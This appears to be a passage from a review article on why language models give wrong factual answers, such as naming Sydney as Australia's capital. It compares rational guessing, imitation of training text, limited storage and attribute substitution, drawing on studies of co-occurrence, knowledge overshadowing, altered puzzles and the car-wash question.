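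The rule understates the effect because it can correct one wrong answer out of seven. On single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% after truthful training. Even so, most of these models had clearly retained the true capitals. A copied mistake can dominate the answers when a question is asked one way and affect them much less when it is asked another way.

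Models may also learn the gist of a false story without its details. Tian and Rizoiu retrained a model on real Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. It then mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Some of the 15 answers did not repeat the false number.

### Too many facts for the available memory

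A model might also have been trained on the right answer but stored it too imprecisely to reproduce it. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate how many errors this must cause. They use rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory about how much accuracy is lost when data is compressed.

Suppose there are N possible questions, and each has one of K possible answers. A learner sees the answers to M of them and has B bits of memory in which to store them. Wang and colleagues prove that its error rate across all N questions is at least

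(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second half covers questions whose answers the learner never saw. It has to guess among K options, so it is wrong 1 − 1/K of the time. The first half covers the answers it did see. Here δ(B/M) is the lowest possible error rate when the learner has B/M bits for each fact, and it falls to zero only when B/M reaches log₂ K. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes about 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. Wang and colleagues work out what happens when a learner with 160 bits has to spread them over more facts than that, out of 5,000 possible questions:

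| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Lowest error rate on facts seen | Lowest error rate on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the learner sees more facts, it does slightly better overall but much worse on any particular fact it has seen. A learner that could store a few facts well and ignore the rest would avoid much of this problem.

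Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models by teaching them random digits for made-up names, stored in a small set of added weights. The models made more errors as the number of names grew, and adding more weights delayed the increase. For names not in the training data, the error rate stayed near 90%, as expected from guessing among ten digits. One model also began to fail on reworded questions at a smaller number of names than on direct questions. These results match the direction of the theory, although nobody knows how many bits of memory the added weights provide.

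Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that when a model runs out of room, stating some falsehoods confidently can be more efficient than forgetting facts. They consider a model that scores each plausible statement by how likely it is to be one of the facts it has learned. These facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements. When memory is short, the scoring that minimises the usual training loss gives every fact the same high score, but also gives that score to some falsehoods. To accept every fact but only a share ε of falsehoods, the model needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact, or about 6.6 bits for 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%. Guo and Li found a similar pattern in small models that learned random strings and in larger ones that learned the identification numbers of books.

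Neither theory predicts the answer "Sydney". Wang and colleagues assume that answers are random and independent, so no wrong answer is more likely than another. Guo and Li also treat all falsehoods alike, so "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is no more likely to get a high score than the same claim about Alice Springs.

A country's capital is usually its largest city, and a model that used this pattern to save space could make the Sydney error. Suppose a model has already stored the largest city of all 193 countries, and each country has ten cities that could be the capital. Storing the capitals as unrelated facts would take 193 × 3.32, or about 641 bits. Storing the rule that the capital is the largest city, along with a list of exceptions, would take less space. Marking the 36 exceptions would take about 134 bits, and identifying the capital among the other nine cities for all 36 would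 take about 114 more, for a total of 248. A model with less room than that could drop some of the exceptions and might then answer "Sydney" for Australia. This is the best case for explaining the error by limited storage, but it only illustrates what compression could do, and models may not store capitals this way.

### Where these explanations overlap with substitution

A guess based on a city's size or fame may also count as attribute substitution. But a rational guesser weighs size against other evidence, giving it only as much weight as the odds justify, and ignores size once it has the fact. Rational guessing therefore can't explain recall failures.

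Limited storage could also cause substitution by affecting what a model remembers. If a model kept the rule that a country's capital is usually its largest city but lost the exception for Australia, it would use city size to answer a question about Australia's capital, and it would have no stored fact to check that answer against.

Mistakes that a model copies from its training text may have begun with people answering an easier question. In Prelec and colleagues' study, some people chose Philadelphia as Pennsylvania's capital. If people like them make the same claim online, a model can learn the mistake without being influenced by Philadelphia's fame. Its errors would still correlate with fame if fame misled the people who wrote the text.

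For this reason, a correlation between fame and models' errors can't show that substitution happens inside the model. Churina et al. and Tian and Rizoiu gave the models false statements to copy, so their experiments show that imitation can produce wrong capitals, but not whether prominence alone can.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about longer reasoning, which helps most when a model can work out the answer. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got it right by spelling out the word. Spelling out words can't give a model a capital city it never learned. For questions about capitals, reasoning can only help the model recall the answer, infer it from other facts or recognise that it doesn't know.

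The table gives the result one would expect if each explanation were the only cause of an error.

| Explanation | Which wrong answer appears? | Does it survive rephrasing? | Is the right answer decodable? | Does longer reasoning help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational guessing | The best bet from whatever clues the model has, such as the largest city; scattered answers if it has none | Yes if there is a strong clue, otherwise often not | No better than the clues allow | It can't recover the fact, but may improve the guess or lead to "I don't know" |
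| Imitation | The mistake that is most common in the training text, even if the city isn't famous | Usually, if people make the mistake in many different wordings | Often, if the training text also contains the truth | Sometimes, if the model has also learned the correction |
| Limited storage | Any wrong answer if the facts are unrelated; the usual pattern if they follow one | Less reliably, because weakly stored facts fail sooner when the wording changes | Partly at best | Only if other stored facts help to reconstruct the answer |
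| Attribute substitution | The answer that fits the heuristic attribute best, such as the most famous city | Yes, unless the new wording makes the target attribute easier to retrieve or the heuristic attribute less prominent | Sometimes; substitution can happen with or without the stored fact | Yes, if the model has the fact and uses it to check its first answer |

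## Do wrong answers favour what is famous or often mentioned with the subject?

If models replace the right answer with a prominent one, their wrong answers should favour names that are measurably prominent. Researchers have looked for this pattern in thousands of wrong answers, but their results are hard to compare, partly because "prominent" can mean several things.

### Three measures of prominence

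Let s be the subject of a question, such as Australia, and o a possible answer, such as Sydney. Three measures are in common use:

overall frequency: p(o) = documents that mention o / all documents

co-occurrence: p(o | s) = documents that mention both s and o / documents that mention s

pointwise mutual information (PMI): log [p(o | s) / p(o)]

Only overall frequency measures general fame. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects co-occurrence for overall frequency, so a name that appears everywhere does not score highly just because it also appears with the subject.

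The measures can disagree completely. Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 mention Australia (the numbers are invented):

| City | Documents | Documents that also mention Australia | p(o) | p(o given s) | Ratio inside the PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 2,000 | 200 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Sydney | 500 | 300 | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Canberra | 100 | 90 | 1% | 9% | 9 |

London ranks first on overall frequency, Sydney on co-occurrence and Canberra on PMI. But a mining town that appears in only five documents, all about Australia, would have a ratio of 10 and rank above Canberra on PMI. None of the three measures takes account of the relation in the question.

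On the strong reading of attribute substitution, a wrong answer must be the correct answer to some identifiable question, such as which Australian city is the largest. On the weak reading, a correlated property sways the answer. A pull from co-occurrence alone would fit the weak reading, because hardly anyone asks which city shares the most documents with Australia.

### Counting words in a model's training text

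Most training text is private, so researchers usually have to estimate how often a subject and a possible answer appear together. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, could count this directly because they studied models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text. The models were three sizes of GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. The questions covered 41 relations, including capitals, birthplaces, employers and official languages. For each subject and possible answer, Kang and Choi counted the documents that contained both.

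They first tested a simple rule that answered each question with the candidate that shared the most documents with the subject. When the candidates were limited to answers that were correct for some question about the same relation, the rule got about 60% of the facts right, about the same as GPT-J. A model could therefore do fairly well on such a test while making little use of the relation. The matching scores don't show that GPT-J works this way, since the rule and the model may have got different facts right.

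The limit on candidates also made it easier for the rule to succeed. For questions about capitals, every candidate was the capital of some place in the dataset, so Sydney could be on the list only as the capital of New South Wales, and a large city that isn't the capital of any place could not be on it.

GPT-Neo and GPT-J were also less accurate on facts whose subject and answer rarely appeared together. Kang and Choi found the same trend in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using counts from the Pile as a stand-in for those models' unknown training text. These accuracy results don't show what the models say when they get a fact wrong.

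For that, Kang and Choi looked at GPT-J's failures. In 38% of them, the model's answer shared more documents with the subject than the right answer did. GPT-J said that Tim Mitchell was born in London (246 shared documents) rather than Detroit (19), and that Google (5,167) rather than Nokia (1,744) owns Bell Labs. The share was much higher for facts that the Pile rarely mentions:

| Share of the subject's documents that contain the right answer | Failures in which the wrong answer co-occurred more | Average share of the subject's documents that contain the wrong answer |
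|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 42% |
| 1/2 or more | 15% | 38% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 42% | 37% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 56% | 31% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 70% | 29% |
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 78% | 30% |
| 1/64 to 1/32 | 85% | 26% |
| Less than 1/64 | 95% | 26% |

Kang and Choi label the bottom row "0", but the right answers in that row appeared in about 1% of the subject's documents on average.

### How much of the pattern is chance?

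Part of the rise from 0% to 95% follows from the definition. If the right answer appears in every document about the subject, no wrong answer can appear in more documents, but if it appears in hardly any, many wrong answers will.

A model that picked its wrong answers at random would produce a similar slope. Suppose there are 100 candidates. If the right answer has the second-highest co-occurrence, only 1 of the 99 wrong answers has a higher one, so about 1% of random mistakes would count as favouring co-occurrence. If the right answer ranks 60th, 59 of the 99 wrong answers rank higher, and the share rises to about 60%. Kang and Choi do not report this baseline, so their 38% and 95% cannot be compared with chance.

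The last column of the table shows that even when the right answer appeared in only about 1% of the subject's documents, GPT-J's answers appeared in 26% of them on average. A city or company picked at random would rarely appear in a quarter of the documents about a given subject, so GPT-J's mistakes probably favoured names that often appear with it. Over all failures, however, the right answers appeared in 46% of the subject's documents and the wrong ones in only 35%. In most of its failures, GPT-J missed an answer that appeared with the subject at least as often as the one it gave.

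These figures also can't separate co-occurrence from fame. London often appears with Tim Mitchell, but also with almost everyone else. Comparing the PMI of the right and wrong answers would have helped. Kang and Choi used PMI as one of their simple rules for choosing answers, but analysed the failures only by co-occurrence.

Kang and Choi's best-known example is hypothetical, and they describe it as simulated. Their diagram shows a model answering "Toronto" when asked for the capital of Canada, because "Toronto" shares 246 documents with "Canada" and "Ottawa" shares 19. These are the same two numbers as for Tim Mitchell. Ning and colleagues did get the answer "Toronto" from GPT-Neo models, but the counts in the diagram don't explain that result.

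### Film directors, singers and birthplaces

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, measured fame and co-occurrence separately. They asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's fame by counting its Wikipedia pages in different languages, and co-occurrence by counting the Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

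When ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) was wrong, its answer was more famous than the truth in roughly 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the topic. This is less striking than it sounds. If right and wrong answers were equally famous on the whole, the wrong one would still be the more famous of the two about half the time. The typical (median) scores show how much the topics differ:

| Topic | Fame of the right answer | Fame of ChatGPT's wrong answer |
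|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 21 | 5 |
| Performers of songs | 31.5 | 39 |
| Birthplaces of basketball players | 75 | 186 |

The directors ChatGPT wrongly named were typically much more obscure than the real ones. Wrong answers strongly favoured famous places only for birthplaces, where the model was least accurate and kept naming the same cities, about 13 different ones per 100 wrong answers. But big cities produce more basketball players than small towns do, so a big city is a sensible guess when a player's birthplace is unknown. Rational guessing therefore predicts the birthplace errors as well as substitution does.

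In a smaller share of the mistakes, about 20% to 40%, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. That may still be the more informative result, because a randomly chosen director would hardly ever share more documents with a film than its real director does. Ni and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model asked for a film's director might name its producer. That would be the right answer to a different question about the same film, which is what the strong reading requires. They don't report how many of the mistakes were of this kind.

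Ni and colleagues also found that ChatGPT was more confident in wrong answers that co-occurred more often with the subject. After they controlled for fame, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, but only 0.04 for birthplaces. A strong association may make the model as confident in a wrong answer as a person would be in a right one, but the data are correlational, as the researchers note.

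### Errors that don't lean towards frequent answers

GPT-4 provides a counterexample. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) gave four models the name of a concept and asked for its identifier in a scientific catalogue, such as GO:0001822 for "kidney development" in the Gene Ontology. The numbers are arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from the names. GPT-4 did best but was right for only 13% of the 42,854 concepts in the Gene Ontology and 37% of the 11,494 disease codes from ICD-10.

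The models often gave the same identifier for many different concepts. Bombieri and colleagues took the 500 identifiers that each model repeated most and checked whether they belonged to concepts that web pages often mention together with their identifiers. They sorted the concepts into 50 groups by this measure and correlated a group's popularity with how heavily the model overused its identifiers:

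| Model | Gene Ontology | ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | No correlation |
| GPT-4 | No correlation | No correlation |

The bias towards frequent answers varied between models and, in GPT-3.5, between catalogues too. It was strongest in the models with the least knowledge, which again looks like guessing.

GPT-4's wrong identifiers on the Gene Ontology, however, tended to belong to concepts with similar names, as if the model had confused "heart valve morphogenesis" with "heart trabecula morphogenesis". The names of the correct and wrong concepts overlapped in wording more than twice as much as for Pythia-12B (0.34 against 0.15, where 1 means identical words). This is closer to the Moses illusion, in which people give the correct answer for a similar subject, than to naming Sydney as Australia's capital.

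However, identifiers are an odd test of substitution, because GO:0001822 isn't more famous than GO:0060993 in the way that Sydney is more famous than Canberra. GPT-4's results show that models don't always favour frequent answers, but GPT-4 might still wrongly give a famous city when asked for a capital.

### Making the wrong options more famous

A better test is to change how famous the wrong answers are and see whether accuracy changes. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They kept each question and its right answer but swapped the three wrong options, using Wikipedia page views to measure fame. In the "trap" version, all three wrong options were more famous than the right answer, and in the "reverse" version, all three were less famous. The "direct contest" version had one very famous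 wrong option and two moderately famous ones.

Abdallah and colleagues emphasise a correlation of −0.89 between being right and choosing a famous option in the trap version. Most of this comes from the design. The right answer is always the least famous option there, so every mistake is a choice of something more famous. Accuracy is a fairer measure. These are the results for 874 questions that each require combining several facts:

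| Model | Random wrong options | Trap | Direct contest | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 34.8% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 27.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | not given | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | not given | 64.6% |

The trap hardly affected the four smaller models, and Gemma even improved. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some very famous options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. Claude and Gemini lost 6 to 7 points in the trap, and the reasoning model o1-mini fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. The direct contest lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points in all four smaller models. Famous wrong options can mislead even fairly strong models, but the effect is modest and depends on the options.

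In another test, five of the smaller models first answered the questions without seeing any options. They then saw the trap version of the questions they had got right, and chose correctly only 52% of the time. Famous names may have displaced facts the models knew, but this can't be separated from the effect of the multiple-choice format without a figure for the same questions with random wrong options. The format may cause many of the mistakes by itself. Gemma-2-9B scored just 33.5%, where guessing at random would give 25%.

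Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction, which treats a model's probability for an option as the product of a fame factor and a "popularity-free belief". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the formula matches the weak reading, in which fame adds to an option's score whatever the question was. Removing the estimated fame factor raised accuracy by up to 54 points. This is poor evidence that the formula describes what models do, because the largest gains came where famous options were most misleading, and in the trap version always choosing the least famous option would score 100%.

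### Knowledge overshadowing

All the results so far come from models whose training the researchers didn't control. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on facts whose frequency they had set. They studied questions with several conditions, where a model seems to follow one condition and ignore another. When they asked the open model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. By their count, OLMo's training text mentioned male AI scientists 431 times and female ones not at all.

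In one experiment, models learned the locations of made-up events, many in one place and a few in another. For example, a training set might contain five events in Dubai for every one in Istanbul. Overshadowing occurs when the model answers "Dubai" for an Istanbul event. To allow for facts that the model never learned properly, Zhang and colleagues calculate a relative error rate, which is the rate of this mistake divided by the rate at which the model gets the common facts right. If it answers "Dubai" for 45% of the Istanbul events and 90% of the Dubai events, the relative error rate is 50%.

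This rate rose as the imbalance grew. GPT-J's rate was 29% when the common location had 10 times as many events as the other, and 76% when it had 100 times as many. Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 51% to 74%. Every training statement was true within the experiment, so the models weren't copying errors.

The same group then looked for a formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which let them vary one factor at a time. They found that the relative error rate R follows

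R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is the number of common statements for each rare one, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Similar formulas hold for two other factors. One is relative length, which is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the words that set the rare case apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the single word "singer" has to compete with six others, so the relative length is 7. A model completed this prompt with "Kim Jong Un". The other factor is the model's size, with larger models making more of these mistakes.

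Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to R. If R were 40% at 5 to 1 and 50% at 10 to 1, it would be 60% at 20 to 1. Formulas fitted to the random sequences predicted the error rates of models trained on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8%. But R can't keep rising in a straight line forever, and it already levels off in some of the group's 2024 results. On random sequences, R for a Pythia model with 1 billion weights rose from 39% to 80% between 10 to 1 and 25 to 1, but only from 95% to 99.5% between 50 to 1 and 100 to 1.

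The finding about size seems to conflict with the capitals test by Hu and colleagues, where the largest model did best. This may be because of how often the rare fact appeared in training. In the training sets made of ordinary sentences, the rare case could be a single statement against up to 100 others. Sydney is mentioned more than Canberra, but a large model has still been trained on many statements that Canberra is the capital.

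Overshadowing is the best evidence so far that frequency can cause a wrong answer, but it isn't quite the same as the Sydney error. In the experiment, "Dubai" was common because it was often the right answer to the question being asked. Sydney is prominent for other reasons and is never the right answer to a question about a country's capital. To apply the idea to Sydney, we have to treat "capital" as the word that sets the rare case apart from many other sentences about Australian cities. If the model ignored that word completely, it would in effect be answering an easier question, "Which city is in Australia?", as on the strong reading. On the weak reading, the model would give the word too little weight. The experiments measured how often the common answer won, which doesn't show which reading is correct.

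### A way to bring back the ignored word

Zhang and colleagues also designed a method to counter overshadowing, called CoDA. It hides words in the prompt one at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without each word. If hiding a word makes too little difference, the method treats that word as overshadowed. It then scores each plausible next token y by

log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the word hidden)

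This score is the PMI between the answer and the hidden word. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and gives Sydney a probability of 0.5 and Canberra 0.4. When the word "capital" is hidden, it gives them 0.6 and 0.1. Sydney's score is log(0.5/0.6), or −0.18, and Canberra's is log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, so the method picks Canberra. The method can only help if the full prompt already makes Canberra reasonably likely.

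CoDA did better than ordinary decoding on every test that Zhang and colleagues report for Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B. On one set of questions about the dates of events, Llama's accuracy rose from 41% to 65%. When a passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, it followed the passage 27% of the time, up from 9%. These gains suggest that the overshadowed words were still affecting the models' probabilities, but too weakly to decide the answer. That fits the weak reading better than a complete swap of one question for another, though none of the tests was about capitals.

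### Why co-occurrence is easy to learn

A model may favour co-occurring words because co-occurrence is the easiest thing to learn from ordinary text. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught models 20 pairs of invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions. One version of the training text stated each fact plainly in ten wordings. The other version put the right pair together no more often than any wrong pair. For example, to teach that Paris is the capital of France, a passage would say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and that France's capital is coloured green. All three cities then appear with France equally often.

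| Test of Llama 3 8B | After plain statements | After indirect statements |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Questions that combine two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The model trained on plain statements could answer simple questions perfectly but often couldn't use the facts in any other way. It also gave the right city about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". It had learned which words go together without learning much about how they are related. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had the same weakness.

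*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, which trained a model on lines of the form "The capital of X is", found something similar. Some of its reworded requests don't use the word "capital". The model named the capital 36% of the time after "The seat of government of X is", but only 16% of the time when "for" replaced "of". It named the capital 19% of the time after "The main city of X is", which could equally mean the largest city. Both the meaning of the relation and the choice of preposition therefore made some difference.

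These experiments show how a model could learn the relation weakly but the pairing of names strongly. They didn't include a rival answer such as Sydney, which appears with Australia more often than Canberra does. Without such a rival, learning which names appear together leads to the right answer on simple questions, so the models' perfect scores on them are expected.

### Can retraining remove the bias?

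Finetuning, which is extra training on a chosen set of examples, made the models much more accurate overall. But they still had more trouble with facts whose subject and answer rarely appeared together in the Pile, even when those facts were in the finetuning data. Kang and Choi therefore tried to reduce GPT-J's reliance on co-occurrence by removing the 10%, 30% or 50% of finetuning examples with the highest co-occurrence, so that the model would train on the harder ones.

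Removing a selected half of the examples, rather than a random half, led GPT-J to learn more of the rare facts in its training set but fewer of the common ones. The two versions did about equally well on facts that weren't in the training set, so the selection had helped the model memorise certain rare facts without improving its recall of others.

Zhang, Li and Wu had more success by resetting part of the model and retraining it. They first trained Llama 3 8B on plain statements. Their tests had located most of the co-occurrence learning in the upper two thirds of the model's layers, so they reset those layers to their state before this training and trained the model again on the same text. Its score on questions combining two facts rose from 39% to 51%, and its multiple-choice score rose from 58% to 71%. Both were still far below the scores achieved with the indirect statements.

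### Capitals that are not the largest city

The simplest test would be to ask current models for the capitals of many places where the capital isn't the largest city, and see which wrong cities they name. No published study appears to have done this with the leading models of 2026. The closest is the 2025 test by Hu and colleagues, which covered 18 open models.

Besides the 42 places where the rival was the largest city, that test included 20 where the rival wasn't expected to tempt anyone, such as Marseille for France. GPT-2 preferred Chicago to Springfield but also Paris to Marseille, so it didn't simply favour wrong answers. A model that always chose the more prominent city would do the same, but so would one that had learned the capital of France and not that of Illinois because people write far more about Paris than about Springfield. With only one rival per question, the test also can't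 show whether GPT-2 would have preferred Chicago to other wrong cities in Illinois.

Today's models probably make too few mistakes on national capitals for a useful test. A new test could ask for the capitals of provinces and districts around the world, let the models answer freely, and record how often a wrong answer was the largest city, the city most often mentioned with the place, or neither. It would also need to include places where the largest city is the capital, to show how often the largest city is the right guess. If models named the largest city more often than its chance of being right would justify, even for places whose capitals they could give when asked another way, guessing would not be enough to explain the errors.

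## Do models answer a simpler question when a cue conflicts with the one asked?

Leading models now make few mistakes about capitals, so researchers have looked for substitution using questions in which an easy cue points to one answer but the question asked has another. They can then change the cue and see whether the model's answer changes. Most of these experiments test reasoning or code, where the model can work out the right answer from the prompt and common sense. They are evidence about factual recall only by analogy, because a model can't work out that Australia's capital is Canberra and has to recall it.

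### Functions with misleading names

Jones and Steinhardt took attribute substitution as the inspiration for one experiment in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*. They started with simple requests that Codex got right, such as writing a function that adds its inputs. They then asked for the function to have a contradictory name, such as "product_plus_2". Across 90 of these prompts, Codex usually wrote the function that the name described:

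| Where the name appeared | Correct | Matched the name | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name given | 100% | – | 0% |
| In the description | 4.4% | 80.0% | 15.6% |
| Below the description | 4.4% | 70.0% | 25.6% |
| Above the description | 4.6% | 51.7% | 43.7% |

A function that matches the name correctly answers a different, identifiable request, as the strong reading requires. But the prompt also contained that request, so Codex may just have followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions. Jones and Steinhardt also point out that programs on GitHub, the source of much of Codex's training data, may match their names more often than their descriptions. If so, going by the name could be a reasonable guess.

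Two of their other experiments are less open to this objection, because the prompt didn't contain the easier request. In one, they asked Codex for functions that combine two operations. Codex got 50% right when the operations came in an order such as squaring the inputs and then adding them, but only 17% when the order was reversed. In 75% of the cases where reversing the order caused an error, Codex wrote the program for the original order. Jones and Steinhardt suspect that the original order is more common on GitHub, though they didn't count.

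In the other experiment, they asked Codex to delete only those files that use every software package on a list. It got 90% of the prompts right when the list had one or two packages. With three or more, at least 80% of the time it wrote code that would delete the wrong files. Often the code deleted any file that used one of the packages, and as the list grew, it more often checked only for the first package. This fits Kahneman and Frederick's condition for substitution in people, that the target attribute is hard to assess.

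### Trick questions

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave OpenAI's models 150 puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third were modelled on the bat-and-ball problem. They also wrote 50 questions like the Moses illusion, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. Antoni Gaudí designed the church, but it is in Barcelona.

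| | Puzzles: tempting answer | Puzzles: correct | Moses-type questions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% | 26% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80% | 5% | 18% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 15% | 59% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 96% | 88% |

The smallest and oldest models gave the tempting answer to fewer than 5% of the puzzles, mainly because they couldn't follow the puzzles. As models improved, the error became common and then almost disappeared.

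The Moses-type questions are the closest of these tests to factual recall. When a model missed the false detail, Hagendorff and colleagues reset it and asked about that detail directly, for example where the Sagrada Família is. They counted the miss only if the model answered this second question correctly. By this measure GPT-3 missed the false detail in 72% of the questions, so it often failed to use a fact it could give when asked directly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) extends "semantic illusion", the psychologists' term for the Moses illusion, to any wrong answer from a model that can answer an equivalent question correctly. This would include answering "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital but "Canberra" when asked another way, even though the question contains no false detail.

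Telling GPT-3 to use algebra cut the share of puzzles where it gave the tempting wrong answer from 80% to 29%, but it then solved only 28%. GPT-4 still solved 88% when told to give the shortest possible answer without explaining its reasoning. It may have seen many similar puzzles in training. Even GPT-3 went from solving 2% of one type of puzzle to solving 92% after seeing two solved examples.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

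A model that has learned the answer to a well-known puzzle may still give that answer when the puzzle has changed. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested this with small edits that made 97 famous puzzles trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all the chameleons end up maroon.

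Models did much worse on the easy versions. Many of their wrong answers closely followed the solution to the original puzzle:

| Model | Original puzzles correct | Easy versions correct | Wrong answers to easy versions that repeated the original solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79% | 18% | 40 of 80 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 31 of 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 48% | 14 of 50 |
| o1 | 87% | 60% | 22 of 39 |
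| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 20 of 36 |

These repeated solutions are good evidence for the strong reading, because each one answers a different question that the researchers had identified in advance. That question was harder than the one they asked, but its answer was more familiar. This still fits attribute substitution, which only requires that the substitute come to mind more easily.

To test whether the resemblance caused the errors, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy versions with a new setting but the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models they tested did better on the rewritten puzzles. GPT-4o improved from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. Many errors remained, so resemblance to a famous puzzle explains only some of them.

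Sometimes a model's written reasoning shows the swap. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's puzzle about a growing rabbit population in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and gave the usual growth pattern. In other cases, a model mixes the two questions. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes by adapting the proof from the original puzzle, but missed the simpler solution of pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons.

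The analogy with Australia's capital is loose. A question about the capital also looks much like one about the largest city, but models have seen both questions many times, whereas Malek's easy versions were new.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models in a later test answered correctly every time. The models might have answered the easier question of whether 50 metres is a walkable distance.

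Li and colleagues examined this in seven open models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They had each model answer immediately, without reasoning, and calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

This is the same kind of comparison as the one between Canberra and Sydney, and a positive score means the model favours walking. Another question was about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

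On the strong reading, a model considers only the distance, so its scores for the car wash and the coffee shop should be the same. On the weak reading, it considers both the distance and the purpose of the trip, so the two scores should fall in much the same way as the distance grows, with the car-wash score always lower. If the model fully took into account that the car has to be at the car wash, its car-wash score should be negative at every distance.

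All seven models fit the weak reading best. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance that favours driving for coffee | Shortest tested distance that favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
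| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven to recommend driving to a car wash 100 metres away. But its score fell with distance, much as the others' did. It got the question right because it only slightly favoured walking even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to change its answer.

The push toward "drive" may come from the word "car" alone, which the coffee-shop questions don't mention, rather than from any understanding of why the car is needed. In either case, the influences add up, as in the earlier example where prominence and the stored fact both contribute to a city's logit. A similar test for capitals could vary Sydney's prominence in the prompt and compare its lead over Canberra when the question is about the capital and when it is about the largest city.

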